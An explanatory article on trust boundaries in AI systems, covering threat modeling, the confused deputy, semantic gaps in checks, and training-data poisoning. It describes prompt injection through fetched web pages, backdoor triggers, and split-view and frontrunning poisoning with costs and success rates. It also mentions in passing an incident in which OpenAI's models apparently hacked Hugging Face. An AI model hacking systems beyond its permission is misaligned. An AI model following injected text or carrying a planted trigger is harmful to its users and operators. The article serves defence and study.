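# Trust boundaries in AI systems: training data, inference APIs, containers and cluster nodes

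## What a trust boundary is

A trust boundary is a place in a computer system where data, commands or running code pass between parties or components with different permissions or security rules. There is one between a browser and the website it connects to, and between two programs on the same machine if one is allowed to read files that the other is not. AI systems contain many trust boundaries because their builders train models on text written by strangers and then let other strangers send requests to those models.

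The term comes from threat modeling, the practice of searching a design for what could go wrong before an attacker does. *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, a post on Shostack + Friends Blog, describes a search of the writer's own bookshelf, where the earliest use was in the second edition of Howard and LeBlanc's *Writing Secure Code*, from 2003. The 2002 edition does not use the term. A trusted component is one on which the security of the rest depends, whether or not it deserves to be trusted. In *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries*, a later post on the same blog, Adam Shostack drops the word "trust" because some of his students remained confused by it. He adds that people use "boundary" to mean a conceptual location, the policy that should hold there, or the mechanism that enforces the policy. A team can easily agree on the location and the policy but never build the mechanism. Shostack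 sees the incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, as partly a failure to work out how the boundaries would hold.

### Principals, permissions and domains

Most of the vocabulary is much older. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and so the unit of accountability. A permission is a particular form of allowed access, so permission to read a file is separate from permission to write to it. A principal can be a person or an organisation, but very often it is a program. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, gives programs their own identities, called service accounts.

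Leviathan Security's *The Calculus of Threat Modeling* defines a principal by what it can access. Two components are separate principals if their access differs in any way, or if they run under distinct identities, as two apps on a phone do. Programs on a Windows desktop all run under the user's identity with no protection from one another, so Leviathan Security counts them as a single principal, even if a diagram shows them as separate boxes.

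A trust domain is a set of components that run under one security policy and one set of assumptions. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2026) defines a trust boundary as existing from one domain to another when the two are distinct and the design lets at least one thing move from the first to the second. Each such movement is a crossing, whether of a file, a request or a login token. Two unconnected databases therefore have no trust boundary between them, even if their rules differ. The definition also makes boundaries directional. Inputs and outputs differ and get different checks, and each side needs different guarantees about what it receives.

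A clinic's website might have a form for booking appointments. A patient types a name, a date and a line about symptoms. The browser sends these to a program on the clinic's web server, and the program writes them as a row in a database. The patient is only allowed to submit the form, but the program is allowed to read and write the whole appointments table. So the text crosses one boundary between the browser and the web program, and another when the program sends its command to the database. The confirmation page crosses the first boundary in the opposite direction, and it must not contain another patient's details.

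How much a trust boundary matters depends on what lies on either side. Leviathan Security estimates a threat's severity by multiplying the difference in privilege between two principals by the complexity of the interface between them. This is a rule of thumb that sorts threats into only three colours, but its results are sensible. In Leviathan's worked example, a blogging service runs the server that shows posts to the public under the same identity as the main server, which handles everything. An attacker who takes over the public server therefore controls both. Giving the public server its own identity lowers the main server's exposure from red to amber. The change does not make the database any safer, because whoever controls the main server also controls the database.

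### Authority and ownership

A boundary can mark a change in authority or in ownership. Authority is what code may do. Ownership here means who may decide how data is used, which may differ from who legally owns it. Saltzer and Schroeder made this distinction in 1975, using "security" for the mechanisms that control who may use or modify a computer or its information, and "privacy" for the ability of a person or organisation to decide whether, when and to whom information about them is released.

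At the clinic, authority changes between the browser and the web program, but the patient keeps her say over how her symptoms are used, since she supplied them for an appointment. If an employee copies the table into an advertising mailing list, in the same database and under the same account, the data moves to a use she did not agree to, even though no program has gained a permission and no access check has failed. By contrast, authority does change when the web program passes her row to the database, but she keeps the same rights over it.

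Some of these ownership lines are legal. Teaching material from Tufts University gives two examples, sovereign clouds, which must keep data within their own boundaries, and health information, which under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, should in some cases not cross a boundary at all. An ordinary access check will miss such a breach because the person moving the data is allowed to read it. To detect it, a system needs a record of what the data's owner agreed to, attached to the data or at least findable from it.

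### Two directions of harm

Untrusted input can cross a boundary inward and corrupt a component that others rely on, which is a failure of integrity. Protected data can also cross outward and reach someone who should not have it, which is a failure of confidentiality.

Military computer security in the 1970s had concentrated on disclosure. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report that Ken Biba wrote for the US Air Force, took up the other half. One of its examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs use it, so nearly everyone should be able to read it, but emergency logistics also depend on it, so hardly anyone should be able to change it. No single secrecy label can express both requirements. Biba therefore gave every program and every object a separate integrity level. In the notation of Young, in *Foundations of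 Computer Security*, where i(s) is the level of a program s and i(o) the level of an object o, the rule is:

**s may read o only if i(s) ≤ i(o), and s may write to o only if i(o) ≤ i(s).**

A program may read only objects at or above its own reliability level and modify only objects at or below it. If a program reads one object and then modifies another, the second object's level can't exceed the program's, which can't exceed the first object's. The same holds through any chain of programs, so unreliable data can never reach a more reliable object. MITRE's proof assumes that the levels were assigned correctly. The report also treats running a file as reading it, since a program gets its instructions by reading them, so the rule covers code as well as data.

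For confidentiality, the inequalities are reversed. A program may read only at or below its own secrecy level and write only at or above it. This is the Bell–LaPadula model, and Young describes Biba's rule as its dual. The two models need separate labels, and a system can enforce either or both.

Almost no useful program follows the strict integrity rule. The clinic's web program writes to an important table, so under the rule it could never read a form that a stranger filled in. Biba described two looser policies. Under the low-water mark policy, a program that reads unreliable data drops to that data's integrity level. This is safe, but the program may lose the right to write to files it needs, and can regain it only by restarting. Under the ring policy, a program may read anything and only its writing is restricted, so the program itself must validate what it reads. Ordinary web software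 works roughly this way, so much of its security depends on correct validation code.

Integrity is harder to enforce from outside for another reason. Purdue University's *Access Control* notes in a lecture on Biba that a program cannot leak a secret it has never read, but it can output bad data without reading anything. Cutting off access to secrets therefore stops a program from leaking them, but no comparable restriction stops a faulty program from writing nonsense into a table it is allowed to write to.

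### The confused deputy

A boundary can also fail even when every check on it works. The standard example is in Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes events about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates users' code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory. A user could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics to a file in that directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the customers' billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there, found that it did, and let it overwrite the bills.

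The compiler was a confused deputy because it used its own right to access that file on behalf of a user who had no such right. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the user's and its own, with no way to mark which one a given write depended on.

He considers the obvious fixes and finds them inadequate. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in the system directory, but some users might have legitimate access to files there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then someone would have to change the compiler each time another sensitive file appeared. Tymshare did let programs choose between their two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Meanwhile, the conditions for opening a file had grown to include fourteen logical operators.

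Hardy's preferred answer is the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access a particular object. The user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a file name. The ticket both identifies the file and grants permission to write to it. A user without a ticket for the billing records has none to give, and the compiler keeps its own ticket for the statistics. Hardy worked for a firm with a capability-based operating system, so he was not a neutral judge of the remedy, but his diagnosis does not depend on it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later gave what they describe as the first formal account of when a program is free of such attacks, and related it to integrity. Hardy's story shows the connection, because an untrusted file name determined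 which file a privileged program overwrote.

Language models make the problem worse. In prompt injection, text supplied as material for a model to work on acts as an instruction to it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests viewing this as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". Language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data, whereas Hardy's compiler at least received the file name as a separate argument. The Record, reporting on the centre's advice, adds that the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not apply to language models.

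### One piece of data in an AI system

Suppose a hobbyist posts advice about repairing a water pump on a public forum. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages, copies the post into a company's storage. The company's own programs can now read text whose content an outsider chose. The hobbyist may keep some say over how the post is reused, depending on the law and the forum's terms.

The company's staff filter the collected pages and add the post to a training set with many others. A training job then reads the set and repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Biba's strict rule would forbid this job because it reads low-integrity text and writes a model that the whole service will depend on. An attacker can exploit this through data poisoning, which means changing the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants.

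When the training job ends, it writes the parameters to a model file. An inference server, which may belong to a different company, loads the file into memory and computes outputs from it. Users reach the server through an inference API, a network interface for sending inputs and receiving outputs. Their requests usually go first to a gateway, a service that identifies callers, applies limits and forwards the requests to the server. Several customers, or tenants, may share the same model and hardware. A stranger's question about pumps crosses the boundary inward, and the answer, which may contain some of the hobbyist's words, crosses outward. If the company stores the question and later trains on it, the question's permitted use changes, as it did for the clinic's mailing list, though the programs that handle it may need no new permissions.

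### Containers, pods and nodes

These programs commonly run in containers. A container is a program packaged with the files it needs and run with a restricted view of the machine. It shares the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else running there.

Kubernetes manages containers in groups called pods. Kubernetes' *Pods* defines a pod as the smallest unit that the system deploys, made up of one or more containers that always run together on one machine. Containers in a pod share a network address and can share storage, so a helper container in the same pod as an inference server is much less isolated from it than a container in another pod. A node is a physical or virtual machine that runs pods, and a cluster consists of the nodes and the services that manage them.

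Those managing services are the control plane, which Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* breaks into parts. An operator sends a description of the wanted pod to the API server, which receives requests to the control plane and is separate from the inference API that customers use. The etcd database stores the cluster's state. The scheduler picks a node that has enough free resources and meets any policy constraints, and an agent on that node, the kubelet, makes sure the pod's containers are running.

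This arrangement is now common for AI. In its annual survey, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2026) found that 82% of container users run Kubernetes in production. *Kubernetes cements role as AI & cloud native backbone* (DataCenterNews, 2026) reports from the same survey that 66% of organisations that host generative AI models use Kubernetes for some or all of their inference. The foundation promotes this kind of software, and the 66% figure covers inference, not training.

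The parts of a cluster have very different levels of authority. A container should affect little beyond its own pod, a kubelet manages the pods on one node, and the control plane decides what runs on every node. Large production clusters often reserve separate nodes for the control plane. In small or development clusters, the control plane may share nodes with users' workloads, so the most and least privileged programs in the cluster can run on the same kernel.

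## How the boundaries of an AI system are found

Design documents rarely mark trust boundaries, as Kim and colleagues point out, so analysts have to find them. They usually draw the system, look for places where permissions, ownership or security assumptions change, and ask what could go wrong at each one.

Suppose a company that sells accounting software wants an assistant to answer its customers' questions. It downloads a pretrained model from a public hub and fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on old support tickets and web pages about bookkeeping. It runs the finished model on a Kubernetes cluster with GPUs, the processors that do most of a model's arithmetic. Other teams and a few outside contractors run their programs on the same cluster. When a customer asks a question, the assistant's application fetches current web pages and passes them to the model along with the question.

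### Drawing the system

The analyst starts by listing assets, the things worth protecting. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends doing this before considering attacks, and its examples include users' trust and safety as well as stored data. It also recommends describing the system as it actually operates, since design documents tend to simplify. For the assistant, the list would include the crawler, the export program that copies tickets, the training job, the gateway, the application, the inference server, the ticket database, the training set and the store of model files.

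The next step is to draw a data flow diagram. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* defines five kinds of element. A process receives data and changes or redirects it. A data store keeps data, permanently or temporarily. An external entity is anything outside the company's direct control, such as a customer or another firm's API. Data flows are the arrows that join these elements, and trust boundaries are drawn as lines across the arrows. On the accounting company's diagram, customers, websites and the model hub are external entities.

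The analyst then follows each arrow and asks four questions. Does the data pass to a different principal? Does it change owner, or is it put to a use its owner did not agree to? Does the receiving program have more or less privilege than the sender? Does either end share a kernel with programs that follow different rules? A yes to any question suggests a boundary. The analyst discards places that nothing crosses. Kim and colleagues keep a separate list of places where something crosses without any check, because a missing check is a different problem from a weak one.

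The question about the kernel is easy to forget because an application diagram usually shows the programs but not the machine under them. Yet a container constantly makes system calls to the kernel, such as requests to open a file or start a program, so there is a flow between the two to draw. Microsoft's *threat modeling tool feature overview* lists machine, sandbox and user/kernel mode among the boundaries an analyst can place on a diagram, along with the more familiar corporate network and internet.

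After marking the boundaries, the analyst considers how each element or crossing could fail. A common checklist is STRIDE, named after the initials of six classes of threat. The table gives the definitions from Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* and applies them to the assistant's support tickets.

| Threat class | Meaning | Example with support tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | Someone files a ticket from another customer's account |
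| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | A contractor rewrites old tickets before the fine-tuning |
| Repudiation | Not admitting responsibility for an action | A customer denies having filed a ticket, and the logs cannot settle it |
| Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | A contractor reads the bank details in a ticket |
| Denial of service | Overwhelming the system | A script files a million tickets in an hour |
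| Elevation of privilege | Having permissions that one should not have | A malformed attachment lets its sender run commands on the ticket server |

Each class of threat violates a property the system should have. Spoofing, for example, violates authentication, and tampering violates integrity. Microsoft staff used to ask engineers to brainstorm threats from a diagram and found that this worked much better with some structure, though that is a trainer's impression, not a measurement. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* advises splitting up any system that takes more than two hours to cover. It also suggests inviting product owners and software testers as well as security staff, since good testers are used to violating a system's assumptions.

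STRIDE leads the analyst towards standard controls, such as code signing against tampering, but some threats do not fit its classes or those controls very well. Suppose a real customer files a ticket written to teach the model a wrong answer. He is not impersonating anyone, and he has permission to file tickets, so he has not changed data without authorisation. The login and form checks pass, as they should. The company's mistake is to believe that a ticket from a genuine customer is safe to train on.

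### What a passed check leaves open

Kim and colleagues built a method around this kind of mistake. A check on an artifact A, meaning anything that crosses a boundary, establishes a set of assertions about it, written Φ(A). The receiving side needs certain things to be true before it can safely use A, and these requirements are R(A). A "semantic gap" exists when the assertions do not entail the requirements:

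**Φ(A) ⊭ R(A)**

In other words, there is some possible situation in which every assertion is true and at least one requirement is false. If the company verifies the signature of the pretrained model from the hub, Φ(A) contains the assertions that the file matches the publisher's key and that nobody has changed it since the publisher signed it. R(A) might contain the requirement that the model has no hidden behaviour that a secret phrase sets off. If the publisher unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data and then signed it, both assertions can be true while the requirement is false.

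The definition covers only checks that exist and work. A bug in the checking code is an implementation flaw, and a rule the designers meant to enforce but left out is a specification error. Kim and colleagues call the checks "syntactic" and include signatures, certificates and login tokens. This stretches the word, but it is sensible because such checks establish an artifact's form, integrity or origin, not that it is safe to act on.

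Their main case is the attack on SolarWinds, whose Orion product monitors networks for companies and governments. The attackers got into the server that builds Orion, and their software replaced source files just before compilation. SolarWinds then signed the altered program as usual, and about 18,000 organisations installed updates containing it in 2020. STRIDE correctly classifies this as tampering and suggests code signing, but SolarWinds already signed its code. Verifying the signature again on the customer's machine only confirms again that SolarWinds signed the program.

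The method therefore traces a gap back to the boundary where it first appears. Here, that is where the build server hands over its output, because the altered program did not exist any earlier. Kim and colleagues propose a control at that point, in which someone independently rebuilds the program from the original source and compares the result with the build server's output. This also closes the gap at the customer's end, which came from the build server. SolarWinds has not published the design of its build system, so Kim and colleagues reconstructed it from public reports, already knowing how the attack had worked.

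Kim and colleagues also examined 75 publicly reported incidents from 2014 to 2025 and sorted the gaps the checks had left into four dimensions. One incident can fall under several dimensions.

- **Identity** appears in 64 incidents (85.3%). The credential is valid, but the person using it may not be the one whom the receiver means to trust.
- **Spatial** appears in 62 (82.7%). An address or file path is well formed, but it leads somewhere that the receiver did not mean to expose.
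- **Interpretation** appears in 59 (78.7%). The artifact has the right format, but processing it causes behaviour that the receiver did not intend.
- **Temporal** appears in 40 (53.3%). An assertion was true at the time of the check and may be false by the time the receiver relies on it.

A cell received a label only if the public record supported three facts: an artifact had crossed a boundary, the receiver had accepted it after it passed a check, and the attack had depended on a property in that dimension that the check did not establish. Where the record was too thin, the cell was left blank, so some of the shares may be too low.

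These percentages cannot show how often semantic gaps cause breaches. Kim and colleagues started with 81 candidates and dropped six because the check was absent or broken, so every remaining incident has a gap by construction. The sorting also looks uneven. They excluded memory-safety violations and injection through missing sanitisation, yet the cases they kept include "pre-authentication memory corruption" and an SQL injection in the file-transfer product MOVEit. The incidents average three labels each out of a possible four. Attacks with several steps will collect several labels, but an average that high means that the dimensions do little to distinguish incidents. Kim and colleagues report no measure of agreement between labellers.

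The incidents are also not specific to AI. Two involve packages used in machine learning, a dependency of PyTorch and the Ultralytics library, but none involves poisoned training data or prompt injection. An AI team can use the four dimensions as questions to ask at each crossing, but can infer little from the shares about which answers to expect.

### The example, crossing by crossing

Microsoft's *Visualize risk* records each flow in a table, along with the elements at its two ends, whether it crosses a boundary, and details such as the credentials involved. The table below adds the two sides of the semantic-gap comparison to this format. The checks are ones a reasonably careful company might have, and every row assumes they work.

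| No. | Artifact | Sender | Receiver | Check | What the check proves | What the receiver still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Web page for training | Public website | Crawler's store | Site certificate and list of approved sites | The page came from an approved site | Nobody planted text on it, and the site allows this use |
| 2 | Support ticket | Customer | Ticket database | Login and form validation | Someone with a valid session filled in the form correctly | The account's owner wrote it in good faith |
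| 3 | Stored tickets | Ticket database | Training set | Read permission of the export program | The program may read the tickets | Customers agreed to this use, and the text is safe to learn from |
| 4 | Pretrained model file | Model hub | Training job | Publisher's signature | The publisher signed this exact file | Loading it runs no hidden code, and the model has no hidden behaviour |
| 5 | Fine-tuned model file | Training job | Inference server | Comparison with a recorded hash | The file has not changed since the job wrote it | The job, and everything it read, was sound |
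| 6 | Question | Customer | Gateway | API key and rate limit | The key is valid and within its limit | The key's owner sent the question, for an ordinary purpose |
| 7 | Prompt with fetched web pages | Application | Model | Length and format | The text fits the model's input | The model will not follow instructions written in the pages |
| 8 | Answer | Inference server | Customer | Encrypted connection and output filter | The answer reached the caller and matched no blocked pattern | It is correct and came from the advertised model |
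| 9 | Pod description and container image | Deployment program | Control plane | Service account token and cluster policy | The account may create pods with these settings | The real deployment program sent the request, and the image holds only the expected software |
| 10 | System calls and GPU commands | Container | Node's kernel and GPU driver | Kernel's permission checks | The container may make these calls | No permitted call can trigger a flaw in the kernel or driver |

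The hash check at crossing 5 doesn't catch a poisoned web page that entered at crossing 1. The training job has absorbed the page into the model's parameters, and the hash matches because the file is the one the job wrote. Repeating the job and comparing the results, the SolarWinds remedy, doesn't help much. If the company repeated the fine-tuning on the same data and got the same model, it would know that nobody had interfered with the job, but both models would contain the poison. To close this gap, the company has to examine the pages before it trains on them or test the model's behaviour afterwards, and neither is as conclusive as comparing two builds of a program.

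Crossing 3 resembles the clinic's mailing list. The export program has every permission it needs, so the crossing easily passes a STRIDE review, and reviewers find the boundary only by asking the question about ownership.

Crossing 8 shows a weakness in the formula. R(A) holds the receiver's requirements, but a customer who receives an answer may well have none about other people's data. The company sending the answer is the side that needs to keep other people's bank details out of it. Kim and colleagues run into the same problem with SolarWinds, where the last of their four boundaries leads from the infected customer to the attackers' servers. They find that this crossing fails the requirement that the destination be legitimate. The notation assigns that requirement to the receiving side, although it matters to the customer and not to the attackers. An analyst should therefore write down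 both sides' requirements for anything that leaves the system.

Crossing 10 belongs in the table even though a kernel bug is an implementation flaw and not a semantic gap in the strict sense. It would rank near the top under Leviathan Security's rule of thumb, because the kernel controls the whole node and accepts hundreds of different system calls.

### How published maps compare

A team can start from the maps or procedures that several groups have published for AI systems in general. These differ on which boundaries matter and how much to trust a supplier.

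*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) sets out questions for security reviews of machine learning at Microsoft. Its main change to ordinary practice is that reviewers should assume an attacker has compromised both the training data and its provider. In one example, a company trains a model on oil futures data from a well-known and trusted website. An attacker later breaks into the site and can alter the figures at will, and the model has no mechanism for detecting the changes. Reviewers are supposed to ask who can contribute to the data, whether its sources gave permission, whether the team could trace a bad entry to when it was added, and whether the team could return to an earlier version of the model. The question about permission covers crossing 3.

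Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* still refers readers to the 2019 document, but Microsoft's newer advice pays more attention to the prompt. *Proactively identifying* treats the steps that assemble a prompt as a security boundary. It adds that many teams find AI systems more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries, but gives no figures. Elsewhere, Microsoft has written that AI dissolves the separate trust zones that its older development process assumed. This fits crossing 7, where the company's instructions and a stranger's web page end up in one stream of text, but it goes too far as a description of the whole accounting assistant, because ordinary software still enforces distinct permissions for the database, the gateway and the node.

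Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, who work at Intel, start from assets instead of flows. For each stage of the system, the analyst lists assets such as the training set, the model and the inputs, and writes down what an adversary could do to each: read it, change it permanently, change it for a moment, or merely add to it. Separately, the analyst keeps a library of known attacks, each broken down into the capabilities that it requires. The comparison is then mechanical:

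**An attack is in scope if, for each of its requirements r, the list contains a capability c that satisfies r.**

Their worked example is a backdoor, a form of poisoning in which the model misbehaves only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. The attacker must be able to add to the training data and to put the trigger into an input. At the accounting company, anyone with a customer account can file tickets and ask questions, so a single customer can do both without breaking into anything. The analyst can reuse the list of capabilities when researchers publish a new attack, and the library of attacks for the next product. But the matching step pools everyone's capabilities in one list, so it can flag an attack that needs two capabilities even when no one person has both. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest recording which kind of adversary holds each capability, which would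 let the analyst spot these cases.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues disagree with Marshall and colleagues about components from outside. They want the analyst to write down what an adversary may already have done to a downloaded dataset or model, but they allow reasons for optimism, such as a record of the component's origin, wide adoption, or a producer that is a large AI company rather than an anonymous account. SolarWinds shows the danger of relying on reputation, since its customers had good reasons to trust it. But a company that assumes the worst about every supplier has no way to decide which to examine first. A workable compromise is to examine every supplier and use reputation only to decide the order. Writing the reason down helps in either case, because a colleague can then dispute it.

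Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, drew a map for language models that companies offer as a cloud service. It has five boundaries:

1. between the client and the API
2. between tenants whose requests share the same serving software
3. inside the prompt, between the developer's instructions, the user's input and outside content such as web pages
4. between the customer and the provider, or any reseller in between
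5. between the provider and its suppliers of data, models and software

They then used the map to sort the research literature. They selected 120 studies from 2,316 search records: 52 present attacks, 18 are measurements or benchmarks, and 50 present defences. Fifty-three studies (44.2%) deal with behavioural integrity, meaning whether the model follows its provider's policy and its developer's instructions. Only 16 (13.3%) deal with whether customers get the model they pay for, whether the service stays available at a bounded cost, or whether anyone can trace its outputs. Some boundaries have been studied very little. Four attack or measurement studies and one defence deal with an adversary who observes other people's requests from outside, for instance through their timing. Supply-chain attackers appear in five studies, and no defence in the collection is aimed at them. Of the 70 attack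 and measurement studies, 45 included a live commercial service, compared with 15 of the 50 defences.

Zhou and colleagues included only representative studies of behavioural integrity, because there were so many, but tried to include everything on neglected subjects. The imbalance in the whole field is therefore probably larger than in their counts.

Most of the example's crossings fit one of the five boundaries. The question and the answer cross the boundary between client and API, the fetched web pages cross the one inside the prompt, and the pretrained model comes through the supply chain. Crossings 9 and 10 fit none of them, because Zhou and colleagues exclude general cloud and hardware security unrelated to model serving. That limit is reasonable for a survey of research on language models, but a team that used the five boundaries as its checklist would overlook attacks on the node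 by the program inside a container.

### What the method misses

The map of Zhou and colleagues also shows that the table of crossings lacks a row for two customers who share an inference server. The row is missing because neither customer sends the other anything. But the server may process their requests together or reuse stored work from one for the other, and when it does, one customer's requests affect how quickly the other gets an answer. Kim and colleagues define an artifact as an input, message, token, software package or response that moves between domains. A delay is hard to fit into that list, so an analyst who applied their definition strictly might never draw the boundary. An analyst can find such boundaries by extending the question about kernels and asking, for every process and machine on the diagram, who else uses it and what they share.

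Diagrams also hide whatever the analyst leaves inside a box. Microsoft warns that an incomplete diagram can lead a team to deploy a vulnerable system, and the missing part may be small. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of a software library that varies the training examples slightly as the training job reads them. A typical diagram shows this whole process as a single arrow from the training set to the job. An attacker who controls the library can alter the data on its way into the model. The stored training set stays clean, and companies rarely save the varied copies because they would take up too much space.

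It is hard to say how closely two analysts would agree about the same system. Kim and colleagues accept that different security architects may find different gaps or rank them differently, but they give no figure. Zhou and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.94 between two coders on a sample of 30 studies, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. But the coders were sorting papers into existing categories, which is much easier than deciding where the boundaries of an unfamiliar system lie. The published maps differ a good deal, partly because they were made for different purposes. A cautious team could have two people draw the system separately and then discuss every boundary that only one of them drew.

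Some boundaries are easy to identify but cannot be enforced where they lie. The clearest case is the boundary inside the prompt. Zhou and colleagues note that it has no enforcement point in current models, because the instructions, the question and the fetched pages are all tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) in one sequence. Developers can train a model to prioritise the instructions or add a second model to look for attacks, but attackers who adapt to these defences have mostly got past them. The boundary between customer and provider has a similar problem. Cryptography and special hardware can protect a customer's data from the provider or prove which model ran, but all ten such mechanisms in the survey require the provider's cooperation.

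Identifying the boundary is still useful in these cases, because the team then knows to put the control somewhere else. A customer who cannot inspect the provider can remove names and account numbers before sending a question. Developers can restrict what a model can do after it reads a stranger's text in its prompt. In a design called CaMeL, one model sees only the user's trusted request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted pages but cannot choose which tools to use. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. An instruction hidden in a web page then cannot change the sequence of actions, even if it changes the second model's output. However, the system can no longer do tasks in which the next step depends on what the page says.

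## From raw data to the training set

A company that trains a large language model takes most of its text from web pages written by people it doesn't know. The accounting company does the same on a small scale with the pages it collects about bookkeeping. Different parties run the steps between a web page and the training job. At each step, someone can change the data, and the recipient checks some of its properties and assumes the rest are correct.

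### The pipeline

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways of publishing a dataset. A distributed dataset is a list of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and every user downloads the content from those addresses. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion images that would fill several hundred terabytes. Maintainers choose this form because storage is expensive and sharing copies raises privacy and copyright problems. A centralized dataset is a snapshot of the content that a curator makes and users download. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of itself, and Common Crawl publishes snapshots of a large part of the web.

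The table lists the usual steps. A snapshot needs no index of links, and some developers label before they filter, so the order varies.

| Step | Who can change the data | Usual checks |
|---|---|---|
| Source page | The site's owner, and anyone the site allows to post or edit | Moderation, if the site has any |
| Crawl | The site's owner, who can serve or withhold pages, and the crawler's operator | The site permits crawling and the page loads |
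| Index of links | The dataset's maintainer | The address worked, and its content passed the maintainer's filters that day |
| Download | Whoever controls each address on the day of the download | The server returned a usable file, and sometimes its hash matched |
| Filtering | The developer who runs the filters | Length, language, repetition and a quality score |
| Deduplication | The same developer | The set holds no other copy of the document |
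| Labelling | Whoever wrote the caption on the page, or a paid labeller | Format, and perhaps agreement between labellers |
| Frozen training set | Staff and programs with access to the storage | Access permissions, and perhaps a hash |

The later steps take place on the developer's own machines, where ordinary access control applies, though an attacker who breaks into those machines can change anything. At the first steps, strangers can write to the data because the web is designed to let them.

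Filters remove a great deal, but they mainly check form. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested filters from Dolma 3, an openly documented training corpus, on pages with comment sections. The first set of rules discarded pages from blocked addresses and pages with odd lengths, too many symbols or too much repetition, leaving 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed a test for English text, and a classifier then rated 47.1% of the English pages as high enough in quality for their topic. About one page in eighteen passed every filter, but none of the filters checks who wrote a passage or whether it is true. Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference in this test, and an attacker can evade it by writing each document differently.

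Labels, like the data itself, can come from outsiders. In most of the image datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied, software took the caption from the page where the image appeared, so the page's author also wrote the label. For fine-tuning, companies often buy examples from outside contractors, and some also use their customers' prompts and ratings.

### Links whose content changes

The maintainer of an index looks at each image when adding its address. A user who downloads the dataset two years later gets whatever the address returns then. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address.

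Domain names are registered for short terms, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name. The new owner controls what every old link to that domain returns. The index hasn't changed, so the user sees a familiar address with its original caption. Kim and colleagues would class this as a temporal gap, because the maintainer's check is out of date.

In 2022 Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten published datasets, counted the images on expired domains, and worked out how many of them an attacker could control for $1,000. These are five of the ten:

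| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Share that $1,000 would buy | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |

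An attacker could control 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M by spending $60 a year on expired domains. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. Older datasets were generally easier targets because more of their domains had expired. But COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some of the first domains had already expired.

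The attack only affects people who download images after an attacker buys the domain, so Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone was still downloading the datasets. They bought six lapsed domains from each dataset, returned an error to every visitor, and logged the requests. To separate dataset users from ordinary crawlers, they counted a download only when one IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests there. They recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

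They then tested the effect on their own machines by training one image-and-text model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset. An attacker who owns a domain cannot edit the captions in the index, so they replaced only images whose captions already contained the label they wanted. The model mislabeled six of ten chosen images. In a second test, a safety filter built on the model flagged nine of ten harmless images as indecent. These are small samples from a single training run, but they show that control over the images alone can be enough to poison a model.

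Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the attack. They searched CC-3M and LAION-400M for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. The only one was in CC-3M, and it belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Snapshots remove the gap between the maintainer's copy and the user's, but someone still has to take the copy at a particular moment. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a bad edit made at a random time is unlikely to enter a dataset. When Carlini and colleagues studied the English Wikipedia, however, it took snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, copied articles in a fixed order over nearly a day, and published its progress. They could predict when a given article would be copied, mostly to within about half an hour.

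They call an edit timed just before the copy frontrunning poisoning. An editor who undoes it later repairs the live article but not the snapshot, which keeps the bad text permanently. Such an edit can fail by coming too late for the copy, or by coming so early that someone undoes it first. The estimated success rate combines both:

**share captured = average over all articles of [1 if the edit precedes the copy, otherwise 0] × [1 − probability that someone undoes it before the copy]**

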